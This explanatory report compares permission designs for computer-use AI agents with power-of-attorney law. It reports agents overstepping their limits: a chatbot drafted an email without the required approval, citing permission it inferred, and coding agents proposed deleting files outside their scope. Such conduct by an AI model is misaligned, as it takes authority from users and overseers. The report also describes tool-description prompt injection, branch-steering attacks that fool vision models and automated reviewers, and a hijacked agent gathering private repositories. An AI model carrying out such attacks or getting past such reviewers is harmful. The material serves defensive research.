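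The permission also depends on the site's honesty. A malicious page could declare a tool called "filter_results" that places an order. The model also reads the tools' descriptions, which can contain injected instructions. Chrome's guidance warns that attackers can manipulate agents through tools the agents trust (Montti, 2026, *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*). InfoQ (2026) reports a recommended limit of 500 characters for a tool's description, which is more than enough for an attack.

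Even an honest site may let users open a page without enforcing the business rule behind it. InfoQ describes cases in which human judgement has hidden this gap. For instance, a shop's staff may all be able to open the refund page, but know that refunds over a certain amount need a manager. If the site doesn't enforce that rule, an agent may issue a refund over the limit. Giving the action a clear name such as "issue_refund" doesn't help unless the site also checks the amount.

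WebMCP is still a draft. In September, *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) described it as a community group's report, neither a W3C standard nor on track to become one. Websites could try it in Chrome through version 156, and ChatGPT's built-in browser also supported it. Microsoft helped write the specification but had left WebMCP off by default in Edge. The designers were still removing and replacing functions, so a site that adopted it early might have to redo some work. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, had announced a similar idea, the "Script Tools API", in July 2025 (Bokan, 2025, *Intent to Prototype*).

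Another proposal, from *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026), is for sites to publish a file called "agent-permissions.json" that describes how agents may interact with their pages. It resembles robots.txt, which site owners have used since 1994 to tell search engines which pages they may visit. The file could help an agent that follows it, but it can't block a click by itself. It would also reflect the site owner's wishes, which may differ from the user's. For example, a shop might allow an agent to place orders that its user doesn't want.

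Even if many sites adopt WebMCP, agents will probably keep using the screen for some time. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expects agents both to click through pages and to use protocols, which he thinks scale better but will take longer to develop (Southern, 2026, *Pichai Says AI Agents Will Click Through Pages And Use Protocols*).

### Planning before looking at the screen

The remaining option is to change the agent itself. CaMeL has a model write a fixed plan before anything reads untrusted text, which seems a poor fit for computer use. An ordinary computer-use agent checks the screen before every action, so a hostile page can influence each one. But a model that plans without access to the screen has no information about whether the browser is open or where the buttons are.

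Foerster and colleagues found that it can prepare for most of this in advance. Their system, CaMeL-NOVA, has a planning model that never sees the screen and a vision model that sees it but can't change the plan. The planner writes a program with branches for the situations it expects. For the calendar task, part of a simplified version might look like this:

```
screen = observe("What is on the screen?")
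if verify_hypothesis(screen, "A cookie notice is visible"):
    click(find("button to reject cookies"))
screen = observe("Which week is on the screen?")
if not verify_hypothesis(screen, "It is next week"):
    click(find("button for next week"))
```

When the program runs, the vision model describes the screen and finds the coordinates of buttons. A language model then compares the description with the planner's expectation and returns true or false, which determines which branch the program follows. The agent's plan has no step for deleting meetings, and a meeting title containing an instruction to delete everything on Thursday can't add one.

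Planning for every likely screen takes a lot of code. CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, where agents call named tools, averaged 52 lines and about 4 branches. CaMeL-NOVA's plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, and roughly half of the steps in a plan went unused in any given run. The system also relied heavily on its observe-and-check routine, completing 35 of 60 tasks within three tries with it and 11 without it.

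Foerster and colleagues tested the system on the OSWorld benchmark and reported that it kept up to 57% of the performance of a leading model. The 57% is based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without protection. With the same model operating the screen, the protected system completed 62 of them within five tries, but only 31 (28%) on the first. Counting five tries assumes that something can identify the successful one. Failed tries also matter less in a test, where each try can start afresh, than on a real desktop, where a failed try may already have sent a message.

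The comparison also favors the protected system because the researchers stopped the unprotected agent after 15 steps to save time and money. Claude scored 37.7% on the benchmark with that limit, compared with 58.1% in published results that allowed 50 steps.

With UI-TARS, a small open model, the protected system completed 51 of the 339 tasks that the benchmark can grade automatically on its first try, compared with 60 for the unprotected model. The apparent 19% improvement from protection, from 24.4% of tasks to 29.0%, relies on the protected system's result after three tries. A strong planner may be able to compensate for a weak screen-operating model, but these results don't show that protection makes an agent better at its work.

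The system used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an unprotected agent. A variant that called the planner again at every step used 29.6 times as many. Performance depended mainly on the planner. On 60 tasks, the results with three very different screen-operating models were within 3.3 percentage points of each other after five tries. All the models in the study have successors, so the loss of performance may well be smaller now.

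The main weakness is that the plan determines when the agent clicks but not what the click does. An attacker who deceives the vision model may be able to send the agent down the wrong branch of the plan or give it the wrong coordinates. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering and demonstrated it with an advertisement made to look like a cookie notice. Many plans include a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

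The researchers then tried to detect the deception. Checking the screenshot against the page's underlying code stopped the attack in simple banners, where the code identified the advertisement, but not in banners whose code the attacker could write. Having a second, independent model confirm each click did not stop a banner whose pixels the researchers had altered so that the vision model chose the wrong place to click and gave a plausible reason for it. The banner got past even when they made the check so strict that it often raised false alarms.

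These attacks are still narrower than an ordinary prompt injection, because the attacker can only exploit steps already in the plan and has to predict them fairly well. Foerster and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the task and could roughly guess the plan. Guessing is easy for cookie notices, which appear on many sites, but a bank transfer is much harder to attack because the attacker might have to deceive the vision model several times in the right order.

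Foerster and colleagues suggest, as a next step, translating clicks into actions with a known meaning so that rules could apply to them. A site that uses WebMCP has already done some of this translation, but it would help only if the agent used the declared tools instead of the buttons and the site described those tools honestly.

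## Who should set the limits: the user, a standing rule or a model?

The user can set an agent's limits by approving each action as it comes up or by writing rules in advance. A second AI model can review the agent's actions instead. A system can also infer permissions from the wording of the task, so that asking for something grants the authority to do it.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They looked for three qualities in the proposals: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Every proposal had at least one, but none had all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission.

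The commercial agents mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and review by a model that users could barely see or control. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions. Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking even when its "Needs approval" setting was on. When asked why, Claude's stated reason was that it had inferred permission from their request. The researchers reproduced this behavior at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic, which may have changed it since.

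### Do people read the prompts?

Requiring approval for each action leaves the decision with the person whose accounts are at stake, but it works only if that person reads the permission prompts. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these prompts, according to a March 2026 figure cited by Parkinson and colleagues. A newer figure from Anthropic, reported by the website hyrax.dev, is 97%.

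Most permission prompts may concern harmless actions, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A test that Willison describes is better evidence. Partway through a work session, each of 1,053 paid testers received a prompt for a clearly dangerous command in place of the real prompt. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it, according to hyrax.dev. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline called approval fatigue. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall in longer sessions.

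Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and paid testers may be less careful than people with their own files at risk. But hyrax.dev also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work. People seem to give more thought to one question about the whole job than to dozens about its steps.

### An experiment with standing rules

Standing rules should reduce approval fatigue, because the user decides once, before the agent starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet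 or reading private messages.

One group approved or denied every action. A second group had automated review, in which a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that were overreach, to the participant. The third group set standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

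| | Approve each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts that participants approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time spent, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. In Yan's adjusted comparison, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than automated review, though the second difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Standing rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the time they saved compared with per-action approval could be due to chance. Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups.

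The rules protected people so little because most of them only required the agent to ask first. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the agent asked, participants usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under standing rules, participants had approved 133 by hand, and the other 15 ran automatically.

### Preferring and committing

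Yan describes this as a gap between having a preference and committing to a rule that settles future cases. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about two examples in each category. In 22 cases, a participant answered "allow" to both examples or "never" to both, but in only 11 of those did the participant set the matching rule. Under "ask" rules, participants also approved 24 of 56 overreach actions that they had previously said the assistant should never take.

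There are good reasons not to commit to a standing rule. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride along with the lounge pass. But this doesn't fully explain the results, because only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for private information, where both actions were overreach and the rule would have blocked nothing useful. Participants couldn't know in advance what would come up that day, so keeping the decision open may have seemed sensible.

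People with standing rules approved more overreach when the agent asked, which is harder to explain. When it wanted to read private messages, 17 of 23 said yes, compared with 12 of 34 in the group that had to approve each action. Part of the difference may be that people who had chosen "never" didn't see the prompt. But even counting everyone, 19 of the 35 people with standing rules let the agent read the messages. Perhaps setting rules made them feel they had already been careful, but Yan didn't ask for their reasons.

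The study also counts an action as overreach if it went beyond the assigned task, even when the participant approved it. For 31 people, their rules required the assistant to ask before calling the airport to confirm the flight. All of them agreed to the call, and some may have thought it was a good idea. A user who knowingly agrees to an extra action has expanded the assistant's authority, which is different from approving a prompt without reading it.

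The day was scripted, nobody's money or messages were at risk, and participants took about 11 minutes on average. The groups differed in several ways, so the study compares three whole designs and can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment ended, though the result was similar without them.

Narrower rules might encourage firmer choices. Yan suggests that after a user repeatedly approves messages to the same person, the system could offer to allow those messages while still asking about new recipients. The system would also have to recognize which rule applies. In a separate test, Yan had a model sort 120 tools into categories by their descriptions. A "never" rule based on the model's categories would have missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

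### What automated review misses

Automated review is now the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so many people use it without having chosen it. In Yan's study, the reviewing model referred every overreaching action to the user, but automated review has done much worse in other tests.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's automated review with AmPermBench, a set of 128 software maintenance tasks such as deleting old files and cancelling jobs. The requests vary in how precisely they specify what the agent should act on. Across 253 actions, the review let through 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authorization and blocked 19.8% of those that didn't, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

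*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions of three products on the same tasks. The reviewing models approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex.

These results differ from the 89% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's reviewer blocked because the two tests measure different things. A clearly dangerous command looks wrong whatever the user asked for. In AmPermBench, an action may look routine and be out of scope only because of a limit the user never mentioned. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files they are. The answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting someone else's, and the reviewer approved.

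In the newer study, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions crossed a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. A careful human reviewer with the same information could have missed them too.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues then expanded each request with a sentence stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete and from which project, and had the products' reviewers judge the same actions again. The reviewers had approved 67% to 92% of out-of-scope actions before the change. Afterwards they approved 8% to 26%, and they also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents redid all the tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Using a stronger reviewing model without stating the limits did not reliably help.

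Automated review can catch obvious danger and apply most stated limits, but it's poor at supplying unstated ones. The researchers wrote their sentences from the answer key, so the sentences were complete, but users would probably leave things out. The study covered coding agents with harmless requests, so it doesn't show how well a reviewer resists an attacker or judges clicks on a screen.

A reviewer may recognize a limit and still not enforce it. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user has authorized an action and how risky the action is. When the limits were stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorization and medium for risk, but approved 16 of them. In its explanations, it usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible.

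### Working out the permissions from the task

If a request already contains the necessary limits, a system could turn it directly into permissions. *Beyond OAuth* does this with a design called PAuth, in which each service works out what requests to expect from the user's task and accepts only those. Suppose a user writes, "If the balance on my Citi credit card is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account." The user signs this text, and the agent's software sends it to both banks. A language model at each bank translates the text into a short program, and ordinary code extracts the part that concerns that bank. For Chase, the result looks roughly like this:

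```
balance = Citi.getBalance(user)
require balance > 1000
allow Chase.transfer(from=user, to=Citi, amount=balance / 4)
```

Citi signs the balance so that Chase doesn't have to trust the agent to report it. The signed balance comes in what the researchers call an envelope, which also records how Citi obtained the figure. Chase checks the signature and, if the balance is over $1,000, accepts a payment of exactly $300 to Citi. If a prompt injection makes the agent try to pay $301 or pay somebody else, Chase asks the user.

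The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 altered requests, such as ones with a different amount or recipient. It stopped all 634 altered requests and, when the instructions were fully specified, completed all 100 tasks without asking the user anything. With the original wording, it completed 71. The other 29 left out details or referred to information elsewhere, as in a request to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels". This is promising for tasks like paying a bill, but people often use an agent because they don't want to specify everything.

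An agent can fill in a task's missing details and ask the user to approve the new wording. An attacker could widen the grant at this step. If the user asks the agent to email a report to the third address in a contacts file, the agent looks up the address and adds it to the task. Someone who has tampered with the file can get their own address into the task, and PAuth will enforce it if the user approves. PAuth assumes that users review every task carefully, which the evidence on approval fatigue makes doubtful. It does at least replace a series of prompts with one description of the job.

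PAuth also requires services to adopt it, read the user's tasks and translate them correctly. A company could put a trusted intermediary in front of a service that hasn't adopted PAuth, but the intermediary would hold the access tokens.

### When the derived scope is too small

Another approach uses the task's wording to choose from a fixed list of permissions. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this on 600 synthetic office tasks from six departments of an imaginary company. The list had 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email. An agent received a permission only if its department was allowed to have it and a small language model predicted that the task needed it. A third check removed risky combinations, such as reading a database and sending requests to outside websites, unless company policy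 allowed that department to combine them.

Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk and measured how much of the total weight the system withheld on 100 test tasks. Department limits alone withheld 27.9%. Adding the task model raised this to 84.4%. Most of the authority an agent could misuse was therefore authority that its department might need for other tasks but that its current task didn't require.

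The 84.4% includes permissions that the system should have granted, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. In 23% of the test tasks, the agent lacked at least one permission it needed. Noyan had set a limit of 10% for practical use and a standard for precision, and no version met both. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, denied a necessary permission in 11% of tasks at its main setting but granted an unnecessary one in 42%. Every false denial causes a failed task or another prompt, so a strict system could bring back the approval fatigue it was meant to avoid.

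The ban on risky combinations removed nothing further when the task model was working. When Noyan bypassed the model, the ban reduced the risk-weighted authority of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but it blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks. Nearly all of those tasks needed only one permission from a banned pair. A system that stepped in only when an agent tried to use both could allow most of these tasks, though Noyan didn't test one.

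All the tasks were legitimate, so the study didn't test what happens when an attacker influences the task description. Noyan expects the model to grant too much in that case. This would be a serious problem if a user pasted a stranger's email into the request, or if one agent wrote the task for another after reading a hostile page. The safest arrangement is to derive the permissions from the user's own words before the agent reads anything else, with a fixed upper limit that the wording can't change. Even then, the wording may not determine which permissions to grant, because a task can have several different minimal sets.

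### Letting authority grow during a task

An agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs more authority. If it has to ask each time, the user gets tired of prompts, but a grant broad enough to avoid asking gives an attacker more access to exploit. Relying on the agent to ask at the right moment isn't safe either, because the agents in AuthorizationBench that overstepped often did so before asking their first question.

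Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege", in which an agent's authority grows when a task needs it and shrinks afterwards. The agent starts with a small baseline and can request temporary permissions, called leases, within an outer boundary that its owner sets. Each lease uses some of a budget that refills over time. A separate ceiling forbids dangerous combinations however much budget remains. Software outside the model issues the permissions and enforces these limits.

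The cost per minute of the agent's extra authority is

cost = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

where each w is the power of one permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. Each h starts at 1 and is higher for permissions requested soon after others, so a burst of requests becomes expensive. The multiplier s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. In the main example, no task may combine untrusted text, private data and a way to change or send things outside. With one of these, s is 1.5. With two, it is 3. The software refuses a request that would add the third.

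Suppose an agent has to fix a failing build in a public code repository. It has already had access to public comments, which count as untrusted text, so the charge for reading the code is 1.5 units a minute. Adding write permission raises the charge to about 14 units a minute, including a small surcharge for the repeated request. If the agent reads for six minutes, then holds both permissions for six more and gives them up, the total is 93 units. If it asked for both at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, the total would be 240. The agent can see these rates, so it has a reason to delay asking for write permission and to give up both permissions promptly.

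In another example, a comment contains an injected instruction to collect and publish the user's private code. The agent requests access to one private repository after another, and its use of the budget climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. After eight repositories, the budget can't support a ninth. The owner then receives a single request for access to 22 private repositories, which should look suspicious when the task is only to summarize comments. The ceiling forbids the agent from publishing any of the code, even after its access to the private repositories ends, because their contents may still be in its context.

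These examples come from a simulation with numbers chosen to illustrate the idea. Nobody has yet shown that agents would respond sensibly to the prices. The budget didn't stop the hijacked agent from gaining access to eight private repositories. The ceiling can also block legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project, unless the owner approves an exception.

If an agent needs the same extra permission in many tasks, the system can suggest adding it to the baseline. Parkinson and colleagues leave that decision to the owner, because a permission that is often useful may still be unsafe to hold permanently.

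The scheme fails if the agent can act without a lease, for example through a browser signed in to GitHub.

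## How does the law separate a limited power of attorney from a general one?

A power of attorney is a written grant of authority from a principal to a representative, who doesn't have to be a lawyer and is often a relative. American statutes call the representative an "attorney-in-fact" or, more recently, an "agent". Like someone setting permissions for a computer-use agent, a principal can't list every act they will want done, and broad wording may authorize things they never considered. Legislators and judges have worked on this problem for more than two centuries.

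### General, limited, durable and springing powers

A general power of attorney covers the principal's affairs broadly, while a limited one covers only named acts, subjects or times, such as signing the papers for one house sale. Under article 1987 of the French Civil Code, which Criminocorpus' *Code civil* (2023) reproduces from the 1804 edition, a mandate (the French term for such a grant) is special if it covers only one matter or certain matters, and general if it covers all the principal's affairs. By that definition, a mandate over someone's bank accounts, investments and land is still special, even if it covers nearly everything they own.

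American law treats the difference more as a matter of degree. Maine, North Carolina, Utah and other states have adopted some form of the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a body of lawyers who draft laws for the states. Under the Act, a principal chooses subjects from a list, so the grant can cover anything from one transaction to almost everything. A principal can also have a broad and a narrow power in force at once. In the Conference's example, someone who has given one representative a very broad power later authorizes another to sign the closing documents for an out-of-town property.

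The terms "durable" and "springing" describe when a power is in effect, so they can apply to both general and limited powers. Under the common law, a representative could act only while the principal still had the capacity to do the same thing, as the practice guide *The Power of Attorney* explains. The power therefore lapsed if the principal developed severe dementia, just when the family was likely to need it. A durable power stays in effect after the principal loses capacity. Section 104 of the Uniform Act makes every power durable unless the document expressly provides otherwise. An earlier uniform law had the opposite default, which NCCUSL reversed because it assumed that most people want to avoid a court-appointed guardian.

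A power of attorney takes effect as soon as the principal signs it, unless it is a springing power. A springing power takes effect only on a later date or after a later event, often the principal's incapacity. Under section 109, the principal can choose who decides whether the event has happened, and if they haven't, a doctor can certify that they are incapacitated. NCCUSL's reason for making powers immediate by default is that anyone trustworthy enough to act later should be trustworthy enough to hold the power now. The principle of least privilege leads to the opposite conclusion. In a survey of lawyers before the Act, 61% said their clients preferred immediate powers and 23% said they preferred springing ones, but 89% thought the law should allow springing powers.

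### Thirteen subjects and what they include

The Act includes an optional form that lists 13 subjects, including real property, banks, taxes, retirement plans, and claims and litigation. The principal initials each subject they want to include, or initials "All Preceding Subjects". Sections 204 to 216 define each subject very broadly. Someone who initials "Real Property" so that a nephew can have the roof repaired also authorizes the nephew to sell or mortgage the house. To prevent that, the principal has to narrow the grant in the form's space for special instructions.

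Under section 203, authority over any subject also includes incidental powers. The representative may sign contracts, settle claims, hire a lawyer or an accountant, read messages addressed to the principal and "do any lawful act with respect to the subject". NCCUSL explains that representatives often need these powers to do the rest of their work.

If a principal grants authority to do "all acts that a principal could do", the representative gets the authority described under all 13 subjects. The grant doesn't include health-care decisions, which other laws govern, or the few acts listed in section 201(a).

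### Acts that the principal must name

Under section 201(a), a representative may do the following only if the document expressly authorizes it:

- create, change or end a trust during the principal's lifetime
- make a gift
- create or change rights of survivorship, under which a co-owner takes the whole property when the other owner dies
- create or change a beneficiary designation, which determines who receives an asset such as a life insurance payout
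- delegate the authority to someone else
- give up the principal's right to a survivor's annuity
- exercise powers that the principal holds on behalf of others, for example as a trustee
- refuse property that would otherwise go to the principal (states may leave this one out)

Utah's current law, in Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2026), introduces its list in nearly the same words.

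NCCUSL singled out these acts because they put the principal's property and estate plan at risk. The list is based on the kind of act, not the amount, so a representative with general authority can sell the principal's $800,000 house but can't give a cousin $100. This may be because a sale at a fair price leaves the principal with the money, whereas a gift brings nothing in return, and a changed beneficiary may not be discovered until the principal has died.

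The law is also stricter about delegation than capability security is, because a representative can't pass on even a weaker version of their authority unless the power of attorney allows it.

Even an express grant has default limits. Authority to make gifts covers only an amount per recipient based on the annual federal gift tax exclusion, and each gift must fit the principal's known objectives or, if those are unknown, the principal's best interest. A representative who isn't the principal's ancestor, spouse or descendant also can't use the authority to benefit themselves or anyone they are legally obliged to support. For example, a friend acting as representative could send the principal's usual presents to the grandchildren but could not write a check to the friend's own young child.

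The form lists these acts below a warning. No single line covers them all, so the principal has to initial each one to authorize it. A principal who skips this part of the form keeps the protection, which makes this a better arrangement than the standing rules in Yan's experiment, where users had to choose "never" themselves and seldom did.

### The contents of a mailbox

The Uniform Law Commission, as NCCUSL is now known, included a similar rule for email in its Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act. Under section 9, an email provider must disclose the content of the principal's messages to a representative only if the power of attorney expressly grants authority over that content. Under section 10, a general power is enough to obtain most other digital assets and a catalogue of the messages, with details such as the sender, recipient and date. A computer-use agent in a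 signed-in mailbox can read every message without an express grant.

The representative must send the provider a written request, a copy of the power of attorney and a certification, under penalty of perjury, that the power is still in effect. The provider then decides whether to give the representative full access to the account, partial access or copies of its contents.

The rule exists partly because federal privacy law allows a provider to disclose the content of messages with the user's consent, and the express words supply that consent. The Commission also faced opposition from technology firms and privacy advocates. It explains in *RUFADAA vs. UFADAA* that the first version of its act, from 2014, would have given people with access to someone's paper mail access to their email too, unless the person had prohibited it. But even that version required an express grant in a power of attorney,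 according to a report by Maine's probate and trust law advisory commission, PATLAC (2014). PATLAC recommended amending Maine's power of attorney law to match. The UNC School of Government describes a North Carolina bill that removed digital assets from the general part of the state's form and added email content to the part for specific authority.

A narrow request for email can fail even when the representative has express authority. In one of the Uniform Law Commission's examples, a representative requests "any email pertaining to financial matters". Someone at the provider would have to read through the whole mailbox to find those messages, so the provider may refuse if that would be an undue burden. A court can then order the provider to disclose everything, nothing or only messages from certain dates. Access tokens have a similar weakness when a service offers only broad scopes.

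### How courts fill the gaps

No document covers everything a representative might have to do. American courts fill the gaps with the law of agency, which the American Law Institute summarizes in its Restatement (Third) of Agency. Under Section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a representative has actual authority to do what the principal has indicated, directly or by implication, and anything else "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the representative reasonably understands them. For instance, someone who agrees to drive a package across the country for the principal may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf.

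A representative's reasonable understanding of an instruction depends partly on what the representative knows. Suppose a business owner tells a human assistant to delete the old invoices, meaning those from before 2020. If the assistant knows what the owner means, the assistant has no authority to delete later ones. If not, the assistant's authority depends on how a reasonable person in the same position would have read the instruction in context. The assistant may then have had authority to delete more than the owner wanted, so the owner bears some of the risk of giving an unclear instruction.

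British courts traditionally read powers of attorney more narrowly, an approach called strict construction. The leading case is *Bryant, Powis and Bryant v La Banque du Peuple*, an appeal from Quebec that the Privy Council decided in 1893. The ICLR report of the case sums up one of its rules as "Power to Borrow must be express". *Secretarial practice*, an old British manual, cites it among other cases for a broader rule that general words don't give a representative general powers, but do cover unspecified acts that become necessary for the document's main purpose. A statement of that purpose can also narrow the rest of the document. In *Danby v Coutts & Co.* (1885), the document stated that the principal was going abroad, so the power lasted only while he was away.

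The House of Lords applied strict construction in *Reckitt v Barnett Pembroke and Slater Ltd* (1929), in which a representative had paid his own debts with checks on the principal's bank account. The Court of Appeal had accepted this because of a letter from the principal to his bankers, but the Lords held that without clear authority, a representative can't "make presents to himself or to others of his principal's property".

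The Uniform Act still requires express words for gifts, but a principal can authorize borrowing with initials alone. Initialing "Banks and Other Financial Institutions" authorizes the representative to borrow money and pledge the principal's belongings as security, because section 208 includes both powers. The power to borrow is still express in a sense, but the words are in the statute, where few principals will read them. Strict construction doesn't help these principals, because it protects against vague wording and the statute's wording is precise.

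### Can a representative agree to arbitration?

Courts have often had to decide whether a representative could sign an arbitration agreement, which has a private arbitrator decide any later dispute instead of a judge or jury. This usually comes up when the representative had authority to arrange something else, such as a nursing home stay, and the agreement was among the papers.

Open Casebook gives the example of Paul, who asks Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books for him. The seller is Paul's enemy from junior high school and adds a clause requiring arbitration of any claims over the bullying Paul suffered there. Adam has authority to sign a contract for the books, but not one with this clause, because no reasonable person would think that Paul's request allowed Adam to give up Paul's right to a trial over something unrelated. The story is based on *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina*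 (2018), in which a tax and estate planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form. The court held that the lawyer had no authority to do so.

A narrowly written power of attorney makes it easy to decide whether an agent had authority to act. The California Courts of Appeal (2016) considered one with "exactly one purpose", which was to direct payments from the principal's retirement accounts. The judges found that it could not be read as covering an arbitration agreement.

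Health-care powers are harder to interpret because their purpose includes arranging nursing care. Charles Logan had authorized his nephew, Mark Harrod, to make health-care decisions for him. When Logan went into a care center to recover from a broken leg, Harrod signed the admission agreement and a separate, optional arbitration agreement. In 2024, the California Supreme Court ruled that the power did not cover the arbitration agreement, according to the law firm Horvitz & Levy in *A power of attorney for health care decisions* (2026).

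In a 2021 case that Horvitz & Levy also describe, California's Court of Appeal reached the opposite result because Janet Gordon's power of attorney expressly authorized her son to arbitrate on her behalf and to arrange her move to a residential facility. He could therefore sign the facility's arbitration agreement, even though he had no authority over her health care.

Sometimes the main contract fails as well. In *Hutcheson v. Eskaton* (2017), which the Caselaw Access Project reproduces, one relative held a power of attorney for health care, and another held a valid one that did not cover health care. The second relative signed the contract admitting the principal to a residential care facility. The court treated the admission as a health-care decision, which that relative had no authority to make, so the contract was void, along with its arbitration clause.

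### General words in French law

Under article 1989 of the French Civil Code, in force since 1804, authority to settle a dispute doesn't include authority to submit it to arbitration (text from Criminocorpus).

Article 1988 has a broader restriction, which limits a mandate in general terms to acts of administration, meaning everyday management such as collecting rent. The representative needs express authority to sell or mortgage property, or to do anything else that only an owner would normally do (Criminocorpus has the original wording). French Business Law's *Article 1155 of the French Civil Code* sets out a similar, more general rule, which also lets a representative with a general grant take steps to conserve property. A representative with a special grant may do the named acts and whatever is incidental to them.

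The words "all my affairs" can therefore authorize much less in France than in an American state that has adopted the Uniform Act. The French rule protects a principal who signed a broad document without thinking about each possibility. If the representative later needs to sell something, the principal can add that authority.

But a principal who has lost capacity can't add powers, which is probably why French law makes an exception for the notarial mandate for future protection. In this mandate, a person chooses someone to act for them if they become unable to manage. Article 490, in the translation by French Business Law, extends such a mandate, even one written in general terms, to all the property acts that a guardian could perform alone or with authorization. Gifts still need a judge's permission.

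| | US general power (Uniform Act) | French general mandate | French notarial mandate for future protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect rent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sell or mortgage land | Yes | Only with express words | Yes |
| Make a gift | Only with express words | Only with express words | Only with a judge's authorization |

Both countries allow broad powers when it may be impossible to ask the principal for more. A computer-use agent can usually ask its user, though it may have to wait for an answer, so the ordinary French rule may be the better model for everyday tasks.

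### Duties that come with the power

A representative can misuse a power without going beyond its wording. Suppose a representative with authority over real property sells the principal's house to their own brother for half its value. The power covers sales, but this sale breaches the representative's duties to the principal.

Under section 114 of the Uniform Act, a principal can't waive three of the representative's duties. The representative must follow the principal's reasonable expectations, as far as the representative knows them, and otherwise act in the principal's best interest. They must also act in good faith and stay within the authority granted. Unless the document says otherwise, they must also be loyal, avoid conflicts of interest that would impair their judgment, keep records, and use ordinary care, competence and diligence. If the principal chose the representative for a special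 skill, a court must consider that skill when judging whether they were careful enough.

NCCUSL points out that most representatives are family members who may own property jointly with the principal or expect to inherit from them. A representative who acts carefully and in the principal's best interest therefore doesn't breach the duty of loyalty merely because they benefit too.

These duties begin when the representative accepts the role, which they can do by using the power. A representative who violates the Act must restore the principal's property to the value it would have had without the violation. The principal can excuse some breaches in advance, but not dishonest ones or those committed with reckless indifference to the principal's interests.

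Broad powers are tolerable in large part because of these duties. A software permission system that copied only the broad grants and the short list of exceptions would omit the rules on how the representative must use the authority.

### Why a bank can trust the document

A bank employee cannot easily tell from a power of attorney whether the representative is honest or the principal has changed their mind, so cautious banks may refuse it. In the survey before the Uniform Act, 63% of respondents reported occasional difficulty getting others to accept powers of attorney, and 17% reported frequent difficulty.

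Section 119 protects anyone who accepts, in good faith, a power that appears to be notarized. They may treat the power as valid, and the representative as acting properly, unless they actually know otherwise. They can ask the representative to certify the facts under penalty of perjury, but they don't have to investigate. Under section 120, they generally have seven business days to accept the power or request further documents. If someone wrongly refuses, a court can order them to accept the power and pay the legal costs, although states can choose to apply this only to powers on the standard form. People may still refuse if they believe in good faith that the power is invalid or doesn't cover the act, or if they report suspected abuse to the authorities.

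NCCUSL describes this as an exchange: banks and others have to accept powers of attorney, and in return they don't have to check up on the representative. The safeguards are the requirement that certain acts be authorized in express words, the representative's duties, and the right of relatives, caregivers and others to have a court review what the representative has done.

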